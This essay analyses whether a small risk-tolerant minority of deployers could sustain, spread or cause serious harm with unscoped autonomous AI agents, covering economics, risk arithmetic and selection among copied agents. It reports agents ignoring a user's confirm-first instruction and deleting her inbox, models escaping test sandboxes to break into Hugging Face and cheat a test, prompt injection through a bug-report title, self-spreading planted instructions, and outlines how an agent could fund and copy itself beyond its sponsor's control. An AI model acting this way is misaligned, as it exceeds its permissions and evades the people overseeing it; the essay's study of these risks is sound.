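# Risk-tolerant minority buyers as a sufficient niche for highly autonomous AI agents

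## Who deploys unscoped AI agents, and what "enough" could mean

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and act over many steps instead of answering once. Companies sell agents that book travel, write code and update customer records, usually with limits such as a specific task, a set of permissions and steps that a person must approve. Some people run agents with hardly any of these limits. They set a goal as broad as "make money", hand over passwords or a payment card, and leave the agent running. An unscoped agent is one that has a broad or open-ended goal, wide permissions and no fixed end point, and whose steps a human rarely or never approves.

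One view holds that unscoped agents will stay rare because customers select which agents survive, and most prefer agents they can limit and correct. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expected economic pressure to favour a middling degree of goal-pursuit, and sketched a possible future in which highly agentic systems exist but are "a small part of the economy". Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this selection to animal breeding, in which people choose for docility and obedience. The objection is that, whatever most customers prefer, a minority of hobbyists, crypto projects, scammers and people who run their own copies of a model might be enough. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "enough" means.

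### The parts of an agent

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, carries out some of that text as commands, such as opening a page, running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold also supplies memory, a schedule and standing instructions, which are the main reason an agent looks like a continuing worker rather than a series of unrelated replies.

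Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* shows how simple this can be. The lab, at Northeastern University, keeps several assistants running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program released in November 2025. Their scaffold is largely a folder of plain text files. One file sets out the agent's personality and values, another is an operating manual, a third holds long-term memory, and daily logs record what happened in each session. Whenever the agent starts running, OpenClaw puts the manual into the model's prompt, which includes instructions to read the other files. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent's continuity depends entirely on these files.

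A timer, the "heartbeat", prompts the model about every thirty minutes, even if nobody has written to it. The agent can also edit its own files. When the lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured a mail program without being told how, then wrote down the procedure so that the setup would survive a restart.

An agent's reach depends on its credentials, meaning the passwords, access tokens and keys that open its deployer's mail, calendar, code or bank account. (A deployer is whoever sets an agent running, whether or not they pay for it.) Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. If such a page is misconfigured, a stranger can read every credential the agent uses and use them to impersonate the deployer to their contacts.

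The last part is money, to pay for the server and each call to a commercial model. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, observe that today a human sponsor normally supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can therefore trivially stop the agent by shutting down the process or revoking the credentials. An agent that held its own funds and earned enough to cover its bills would no longer depend on the sponsor's money, although whoever ran its server could still switch it off.

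### Scoped and unscoped goals

An agent told to "book this flight, ask before paying" has a task with a clear end. It needs a web browser and perhaps a calendar, and a person must approve the payment, which is the one step that is hard to undo. If the same agent is told to "make money, indefinitely", no amount of money completes the task. Nearly any tool might help, so there is always some reason to grant another permission, and a person who insisted on approving every step would soon be the slowest part of the operation.

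The same model could run both agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and they grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The flight agent's user is an approver, who hears from it only when it meets an obstacle or is about to take a consequential action. The money-making agent's deployer is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an off-switch.

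Commercial products can already accept broad goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and included only products that could pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". Developers restrain these products at selected points. Some browser agents, for instance, stop for the user only at risky steps such as logging in and paying, and 20 of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four run autonomously with no documented stop option, so the difference between mainstream and hobbyist agents is less clear than it might seem.

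Removing human approval is not enough to make an agent unscoped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace step-by-step user approval in new sessions of the company's coding agent on most plans. A programmer who leaves that agent alone for an afternoon still expects a finished piece of code. Feng and colleagues make a similar point with an agent that runs all day unsupervised but has access only to a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can do almost nothing. An unscoped agent combines an open goal, broad permissions, no end point and no supervisor, and real agents have these features in varying degrees.

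A deployer may also try to limit an agent and fail. Krebs on Security retells how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. Her instruction was only in a prompt, and nothing in the software enforced it. She could not stop the agent by messaging it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

### Four groups with different reasons

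The risk-tolerant minority consists of deployers who accept, ignore or pass on to others the risks that put most buyers off. Surveys give only a rough idea of its size. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of everyday tasks, such as booking travel or finding a recipe, they would want an AI system to do, and 15% of the answers were "the entire amount". Wanting an AI to handle a whole booking doesn't imply wanting one that runs indefinitely, so 15% probably overstates the demand for unscoped agents by a wide margin.

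Curiosity drives many of the hobbyists. The Bau Lab's summary of its approach, "give an agent a workspace and see what it builds", also describes much of this group, though convenience matters too. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw, according to the value at stake in each. Autonomy came first, at 19.9% of posts, just ahead of dependability. One user was getting the agent a phone number and a debit card "with access to capital". Another, who had helped other people repair their setups, had noticed that the setups that last belong to owners who can explain in one sentence what the agent does. This suggests that many hobbyist agents are, or soon become, fairly scoped.

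Backers of crypto projects may fund an agent as speculation, hoping that a digital coin attached to it will rise in price, which does not require anyone to find the agent useful. *The Agent Economy* (2026) envisions agents with identities independent of any human operator, each holding a crypto wallet, the cryptographic keys that let their holder move digital currency without a bank account. Most existing work is more modest. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds many contract-auditing tools and trading agents with bounded permissions, but very little work on agents that would fund themselves from their own revenue. Operators can still control an agent that has a wallet, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, because they can shut down the model or the servers.

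Scammers and other criminals differ from both in that the harm falls on other people, so they have less reason than a careful buyer to avoid an agent that might empty the wrong account. Krebs on Security describes an attacker of limited skill who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. A person directed that campaign, so it is evidence that criminals want to use AI but only weak evidence that they want unscoped agents.

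A second case from the same report comes closer. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used a model to sort such reports automatically. Through that model and several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. The machines' owners had not chosen OpenClaw, so their preferences about agents did not affect whether it ran.

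The remaining group wants freedom from a provider's rules. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or supervision, so no company can refuse a request or close the account. Choosing such a model doesn't determine what the agent is for. At the Bau Lab, two assistants run on Claude, a commercial model, and two on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight one, all with the same kind of scaffold. One of the Kimi agents has the mild job of researching and summarising AI news. People also choose open-weight models for their price and performance. Ma and colleagues quote a Reddit user who was planning to replace one such model with another simply because the first had worked badly.

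The groups overlap. A hobbyist may run an open-weight model and give it a wallet, and the attacker with the 600 devices relied on ordinary commercial services. Adding up estimates for each group would therefore count some deployers twice. It would also include many people whose agents have narrow jobs.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The least demanding meaning is persistence: the minority keeps some unscoped agents in existence. This requires a niche, a set of deployers and income sources large enough to keep that kind of agent running, and the arithmetic is simple. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when

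E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of operating it over the same period, including model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A deployer who adds a subsidy S relaxes the condition to

E[R] + S ≥ C

and if S covers the whole bill, the agent can earn nothing at all and still run. Persistence is therefore compatible with complete commercial failure, for as long as somebody is willing to pay.

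Growth asks for more. Either the number of unscoped agents rises, or the practice spreads from enthusiasts to ordinary users. It can happen through people, when more of them decide to deploy such agents or when companies copy what hobbyists have built. In principle it can also happen through the agents themselves, if they rent servers and start copies. For that case Qu and colleagues give the condition

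λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

meaning that new copies come online faster than anyone removes old ones. They offer it as a test of whether a lineage of agents survives, but a population for which it stays true is also getting bigger.

The two routes affect the argument about customers differently. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Boudry, Quillette, 2026) uses a distinction from the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. People, even if reckless, remain in charge of reproduction when agents spread through deployers, but they would not if agents copied themselves. Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

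Serious harm here means large-scale damage to people who never chose to run the agent, which excludes Yue's lost emails. It does not require a growing or lasting population of agents, because a single agent with the wrong credentials might cause it in a week and then disappear. A large and growing population of unscoped agents, meanwhile, might do nothing worse than fill websites with junk. The possible damage depends on what the agents can do and what they can reach, and the number of agents is a poor guide to either.

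Suppose a hobbyist tells an agent to make money indefinitely and pays $40 a month for its model and server. The agent writes blog posts that earn $3 a month, and the hobbyist covers the other $37 because he finds this entertaining. The agent persists, but it makes no copies, none of the hobbyist's friends wants one, and the only harm is that a few people read a bad blog post. The Bau Lab's assistants are a similar real case, since their goals are looser than booking a flight and the lab keeps them running. One of them, Flux, began in a conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of through human setup, so strictly speaking the population has grown by one.

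## The case that cautious mainstream buyers limit the risk

People who expect unscoped agents to stay marginal can accept that a minority will always keep some running and still doubt that the agents will multiply or do much damage. Grace's essay gives the most detailed version of this argument.

### Why buyers would stop short of maximum agency

Grace starts from utility maximisation, the idea that makes goal-directed machines look dangerous. A utility function assigns a value to every outcome, and a utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to score highest. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to control almost everything, because money, energy and influence are nearly always useful. No physical machine can do all the computation that utility maximisation requires, so Grace calls real systems that push towards goals "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum.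 An ordinary thermostat is near one end. A cleverer thermostat might open and close the windows to keep a room at 68 degrees, and one near the far end would renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire for the same purpose.

The economic question is how much goal-directedness buyers want in their machines. People pay for it because it saves them from working out what an objective requires and asking the machine for each piece. A "weak pseudo-agent" already saves a good deal of that work. It makes an outcome much more likely, but doesn't search for novel routes to it or modify itself. Grace imagines a household robot that reliably tidies up using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and has no tendency to become anything more.

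A stronger agent would save its owner more planning. But if strong agents are as hard to control as the people who fear them believe, they will also do damage short of ending the world. An owner who described the goal slightly wrong would keep getting harmful results they didn't expect. Buyers should therefore settle at a level of agency where the help still outweighs the damage, well short of the maximum. This argument assumes that strong agency is dangerous, so the greater the danger, the less strong agency a careful buyer should want.

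Grace uses no symbols, but a standard piece of economics makes the structure clearer. Let a be the degree of agency, B(a) its value to the buyer, D(a) the damage it does to the buyer, and X(a) the damage it does to everybody else. Buyers who look after their own interests keep adding agency until

B′(a) = D′(a)

where the prime marks the effect of a little more agency. Counting everyone's interests, the best level satisfies

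B′(a) = D′(a) + X′(a)

and if more agency means more harm to others, that level is lower. This is Grace's own caveat: the market will probably favour more agency than is socially optimal, because some of the side effects are harms to others, although she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it. The caveat matters more for some deployers than for others. For a scammer nearly all the damage is in X, and a hobbyist with nothing valuable on the machine also has a small D.

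Her supporting evidence, which she calls minor, is that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. That is true of many jobs, but companies also give executives wide discretion and pay them a lot to use it, usually under the oversight of a board and auditors.

Grace then describes what the world might look like if she is right. Most demand is for systems that turn inputs into outputs in a known way, as GPT and DALL-E did in 2022. Many vaguely agentic systems cause little trouble, and the few that are at least as agentic as humans have only a small place in the economy. Her description of demand no longer fits well, since companies now sell agents that accept broad goals. In another of her sketches, which fits 2026 better, AI systems make strategic plans to raise a retailer's profits, but they work much as a person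 in that job would and rarely do anything shocking.

### Poor control as a product defect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They accept that companies will always be tempted to let a system do larger tasks from start to finish. But this makes the work harder to follow and correct, and they expect the risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control. They also expect trust to come in stages. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

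Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for cautious deployment, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety contributed to commercial success. But they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, so regulators were partly responsible for the outcome. That check doesn't apply to an AI agent running on a laptop, which needs no licence.

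They offer a counterexample to their own argument, which is that market forces arguably failed to make social media companies take safety seriously. This was partly because it is so hard to trace a social harm to a particular recommendation algorithm, whereas it is clear whose car was involved in a crash. Unscoped agents could resemble either case, depending on whether the people they harm can find out who deployed the agents.

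Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI systems through monitoring, periodic audits, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the rule that a system gets access only to what its task requires. They expect that requiring a person to approve every action would remove most of the benefit of automation. Either the person would start to approve actions without properly checking them, or a less safe competitor would win. A company could therefore drop step-by-step approval and still be a cautious buyer in their sense.

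The market argument is weakest where a minority of buyers could do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a failure by a relatively inconspicuous deployer might be catastrophic, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself. They class this danger as speculative and rely on other defences, such as better security for critical infrastructure, rather than on buyers' caution. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a broader objection, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models will make such reassurances irrelevant.

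### The minority uses what the majority paid for

Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and developers expect customers to pay for it, so money, computing power, talent and training data tend to follow mainstream demand. Risk-tolerant buyers such as hobbyists and scammers are too small a market to fund a frontier model of their own, so they use models built for programmers and office workers.

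The evidence fairly consistently suggests that those customers want limited autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a predefined sequence, and the only team that allowed unconstrained exploration confined it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. Research prototypes ran for many more steps, so deployed agents seem to get less autonomy than prototypes. The teams' biggest problem was reliability.

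Pan and colleagues collected these answers between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and the numbers are probably out of date. They still suggest that paying customers ask developers for reliability. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed commercial models, so a developer that wants their business has good reason to work on reliability and much less reason to gather training data on how an agent might support itself for months without a deployer.

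Some of the resulting caution is trained into the model, so it reaches risk-tolerant buyers too. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company trains its Claude models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A hobbyist who runs Claude in a scaffold with no approval steps still gets a model with that training, though the scaffold may include instructions to continue without asking.

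However, the minority also inherits the capabilities, which is the main weakness of the argument from share. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that some of the traits an agent would need to sustain itself are the ones that make models useful to businesses. Other such traits are likely to develop as models get better at long tasks. An agent that can work on a program all night, diagnose a failed installation and find a way around it has learned much of what "make money, indefinitely" requires, without anyone having to train it for that purpose. Restraint may also be easier to remove than skill, at least for someone who can retrain an open-weight model.

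A small share of spending does limit how many agents risk-tolerant buyers can run because, as Ball points out, frontier models cost far more to run than most software. This is a decent reason to doubt rapid growth, but a much weaker reason to expect little harm, since a single agent could cause serious harm.

### How much oversight ordinary users keep

If mainstream buyers are as cautious as this view requires, the way they use agents should reflect that caution. The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the service that gives other companies' software access to Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of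 the actions looked irreversible.

The researchers treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because, when they checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result.

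The study is poorly suited to finding the minority of risk-tolerant buyers. It covers a single provider, so it misses agents on open-weight models, and to protect privacy it leaves out any kind of task that only a few customers perform. It did include one group of calls from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

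New Claude Code users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

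Later figures suggest that users are less careful about permissions. In its August 2026 announcement of the automated check, Anthropic reported that people approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one routine permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have cared less because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. Fatigue still looks like a large part of the explanation, because refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The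 developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Independent studies find the same gap between what people want and what they check. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access, meaning full control of the machine. Fewer than half believed they read permission requests carefully, and a fifth approved them by default. Yet 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, which fits Anthropic's finding about experienced users.

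People without a software background may find it harder still. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent was about to act. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

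Surveys of businesses give mixed results, partly because their questions differ. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% of respondents to one survey trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and that 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) described a survey by the technology company Caylent in which 59.5% of business leaders said they already ran agents autonomously in production. That figure combines 36% who did so within defined guardrails and 23.5% who reported broader deployment. Everyone in the sample was already exploring agents, so it probably overstates adoption among businesses generally. Businesses that want guardrails also do not always have them. Deloitte found in its 2026 survey that around 80% of organisations lacked mature controls, such as clear boundaries on which decisions an agent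 may make alone.

The data support a fairly modest version of the cautious-buyer view. Most people give agents bounded jobs, keep some things off limits and want to be able to step in. But they don't want to supervise, and when a product asks them to, many click "yes". This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about rubber stamps. Mainstream caution therefore depends heavily on the limits that companies build into their products. If a company loosened its defaults, many of its customers might take on more risk without ever deciding to.

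### Hard objectives and unreleased models

Some critics of Grace point to people who would build strong agents whatever most buyers preferred. Others doubt that even the careful majority is safe, because the danger comes from the difficulty of the objective. A weak pseudo-agent can drive a car across town without inventing anything. But if buyers wanted to prevent all disease, which humanity does not know how to do, a system that reliably did so would have to find methods no person had thought of, whether or not it resembled a utility maximiser inside. Many effective ways to achieve a hard goal involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

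Competition can also make an ordinary objective hard. Placing advertisements well enough to win an election may be manageable until the other party has an AI system doing the same. The critics agree that people will not knowingly buy something that ruins them, but they worry that buyers will not notice the damage, or that methods of control will work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. Grace's argument holds only if the damage appears early and in small amounts, while buyers can still respond.

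This is a serious objection, though difficulty alone probably doesn't make a task dangerous. A system can work on a very hard mathematical problem with a fixed budget and no access to anything outside its sandbox. The worrying objectives require it to act in the world for a long time, often against opposition, and mainstream buyers certainly have some of these. If the critics are right, hobbyists and scammers are a less distinctive problem, because respectable customers would be paying for the same kind of agent.

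Events in 2026 showed another limit to what buyers can do. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test (Fortune, 2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that some of their models had also broken into real systems during testing before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

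No customer had chosen or started those agents. Buyers' preferences affect which products a company sells and how it restrains them, but a developer must run a model to find out whether it is fit to sell. Customers who hear about such an incident can leave the company, but only after the break-in has happened.

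## The case that a small minority of deployers is enough

Cautious buyers limit only the agents they run themselves. Other people's agents have access to the same internet, and a few of them might do more damage than all the rest. Qu and colleagues argue that the world could not ignore self-sovereign agents even if they were rare. Such agents would pay for, maintain and extend their own operation without any human. Qu and colleagues point out that early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains also looked marginal but had lasting effects. These examples prove little by themselves, because most marginal software stays marginal. The more detailed arguments are about how a small number of deployers could have a large effect.

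### Many small chances

Suppose that n people each run an unscoped agent for a year, and that each agent has the same small probability p of causing a particular harm, such as disabling a hospital's computers. If what happens to one agent has no bearing on the others, the probability that none of them causes the harm is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one does is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

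Nobody knows the value of p for any serious harm. As an invented example, let it be 1 in 10,000:

| Deployers | Chance of at least one such harm in a year | Average number of harms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% | 10 |

Ten thousand people would be a tiny share of the market for AI agents, but in this example they are enough to make the harm more likely than not. The table also shows why shrinking the minority could help, since the chance falls to 9.5% with 1,000 deployers and 1% with 100. The benefit is less obvious when the group is very large. If half of the 100,000 deployers stopped, the chance of at least one incident would still be about 99%, although the average number of incidents would fall from ten to five. More years have the same effect as more deployers, so 10,000 deployers who continue for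 three years have a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once.

The same arithmetic shows when the cautious majority adds little to the total risk. Ten million cautious buyers whose agents each have a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing the harm in a year would together produce a risk of about 1%, compared with 63% from the 10,000 risk-tolerant deployers. But if the cautious buyers' agents were only a thousand times safer than the others, at 1 in 10 million, the two groups would contribute equally. The argument therefore depends on how much more dangerous an unscoped agent is than an ordinary one, which nobody has measured.

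Real deployers also differ in how much risk they run. One person who gives an agent an administrator's password at a large company, and so runs a 10% risk, adds about as much danger as 1,050 people who each run a 1 in 10,000 risk. Counting hobbyists could therefore badly overstate or understate the danger.

### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply a similar formula to decisions instead of accidents. They imagine N people who can each take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each goes ahead if they judge the value of the step to be positive. Its true value V is negative, but each person's estimate contains a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, a given person wrongly goes ahead with probability

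p = 1 − F(−V)

and the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

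Their clearest historical example is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one of them, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model assumes that people are trying to benefit everybody, so it fits a well-meaning hobbyist or open-source developer better than a scammer. It also implies that people who deploy unscoped agents are unreliable judges of the agents' safety, because they are disproportionately the ones who underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a vote, a law or a shared norm. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting in a group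 of four is an estimated value of 1 instead of 0. These remedies work only if people realise that others face the same choice. Potential deployers of unscoped agents mostly don't know each other, and new ones can appear whenever somebody downloads the software.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the fair objection that a lot of historical progress came from people who acted without general approval. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might look bad if tested against the past, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. The curse also applies only to steps that are harmful on balance. Many hobbyist experiments with agents are harmless, and some teach people useful things about how agents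 fail, so the model doesn't show whether the typical unscoped agent is a mistake.

### Shared software and the need for scale

The formula for many small chances assumes that the chances are independent, which is unrealistic for AI agents. Most of them run on one of a few models inside one of a few scaffolds, so a single flaw can affect thousands at once. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, mentions farmers who plant several varieties of seed so that one disease cannot wipe out a whole field. Thousands of hobbyists who install the same agent program lack that protection.

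Shared software leads to failures in fewer years, but more of them at once, as another invented example shows. Suppose that agents are harmless in 99 years out of 100, but that in the remaining year a bad software update gives each of them a 1-in-100 chance of causing the harm. Each agent's average risk is still 1 in 10,000 a year. With 10,000 deployers, the chance of any incident in a given year is 1% instead of 63%, but a bad year would have about 100 incidents.

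This affects the most natural objection to the argument, which is that one incident is usually not enough to cause serious harm. An agent that empties a company's account does real damage, but the world already copes with a lot of similar damage. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the global cost of cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year and still considers it largely manageable. Perhaps serious harm would require ten such failures in the same year. If there are 10,000 agents and their failures are independent, the probability of that is about one in nine million, and the argument from numbers mostly fails. If the agents share a flaw like the bad update, the probability is still about 1%.

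If only large-scale failures matter, then the components hobbyists share matter more than the number of hobbyists. The attack on the coding assistant Cline put OpenClaw on thousands of machines through an official update, and is a mild example of how a shared component could fail. Shared components can also lower the risk. Caution trained into a model reduces p for everybody who uses it, and a security fix can reach most deployers within days, though people who run their own copy of a model or scaffold have to install the fix themselves.

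Some harms don't require action on a large scale. Publishing dangerous information is one example, because nobody can take it back. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it when only four governments were thought to have it. Releasing something that reproduces, as Austin did with his rabbits, is another example, because it can spread without further releases.

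### Limited AI systems as guards

Mainstream AI systems that are too limited to be dangerous may also be too limited to stop a dangerous agent. People who accept that somebody will eventually run such an agent often expect other AI systems to stop it. But critics of Grace pointed out in 2022 that mainstream systems are usually thought safe because they do not plan ruthlessly over long periods in pursuit of a goal. To protect everybody from an agent that does plan this way, they would need to foresee what it might try and prevent it. If they had enough foresight and force to do that, it would be harder to feel safe merely because they are limited. The more groups build such systems, the more likely it becomes that one of them builds the dangerous kind.

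A guard also has to respect rules that an attacker can ignore. It cannot lawfully break into a stranger's server to shut down an agent, and it may have to wait for a person to approve its actions. In Hendrycks's example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "don't break the law" can do, and more. The less scrupulous agent does better on the few occasions when the extra options are useful.

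But foresight doesn't require an open-ended goal. A company can ask a system to list every way into its network. The system has to reason as an attacker would to produce a good list, but it then stops, and people decide what to do. Defenders also don't have to predict a particular agent's plan, because fixing a vulnerability protects against any attacker who might have used it. Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding weaknesses at least as soon as attackers do and repairing them.

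Defenders may also have better models, because the risk-tolerant minority uses models that developers have released, while developers can use newer ones and far more computing power. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers it plausible that the first AI systems to seek power against their developers' wishes will be roughly as powerful as humanity, or weaker. One reason is that a model that expects to be replaced within months might act before it is ready. Such early failures would give people some warning. The essay is about powerful new models. A scammer's agent may run on an older open-weight model, which should be even easier to defend against.

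The guards probably have the advantage against a hobbyist's agent, at least where somebody deploys them. A well-funded company can deploy them more easily than a small hospital, and a pensioner who answers a convincing phone call may have no guard at all. The dilemma becomes more worrying if attacks start to happen faster than people can approve responses. Cautious organisations would then have a strong reason to defend themselves with unscoped agents, and the minority would have made such agents more common among buyers who did not want them.

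### Selection among copied agents

In the arguments so far, what the minority's agents do depends on their deployers' choices and on luck. A different argument is that agents that can copy themselves will get better at spreading, even if nobody intends it.

Copying an agent is much easier than copying a model. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. An OpenClaw agent's own text files come to around 50 kilobytes, some twenty million times less, and the rest of the scaffold is free to download. An agent whose deployer has given it an account with a server company could rent a machine, install OpenClaw, copy the files across and start the program. Current models can do each of these steps. The new agent would still need access to a model, and somebody would have to pay for that unless the agent could earn enough to cover the bill.

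Text files are also easy to change. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model which reproduces by copying its weights (its numerical parameters) does not evolve, because the copies are identical and evolution requires them to differ. A model could vary its copies by retraining each one on slightly different material, but an agent only has to edit a sentence in its instructions.

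Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions depends on DNA, and he argues that competing AI agents will meet all three. He expects selection to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and keep themselves running, because such agents would leave more successors. He thinks it would not be enough for some developers to build considerate agents, because others would build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

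To see how fast this could work, suppose that 1% of a population of copied agents have an instruction that makes them leave 10% more copies each week than the rest. After t weeks, the ratio of these agents to the others is

(1/99) × 1.1^t

and they make up half the population after about 48 weeks. That is true even if people are deleting agents so quickly that the whole population is shrinking. Selection can thus make the surviving agents harder to remove without making them numerous, and it supports the claim about growth only if new copies also appear faster than old ones vanish.

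Some experimental evidence suggests that agents' text files can evolve. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers planted instructions that led one agent to pass them on to another. Between agents they wiped the conversation, the memory file and any other files, so that the instructions could survive only in the file that defines the agent's personality. After 20 steps they sorted the surviving texts into strains and tested how well each spread in a single step. For two payloads, some strains had changed in ways that made them spread better. Some versions of one payload, a crypto advertisement, had acquired a passage that encouraged further changes. Two other payloads stayed close to their original wording.

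The instructions in this experiment spread between agents that were already running, and no agent had to rent a server or pay for a model. So the experiment supports the idea that selection can act on these files, but not that the number of agents would grow.

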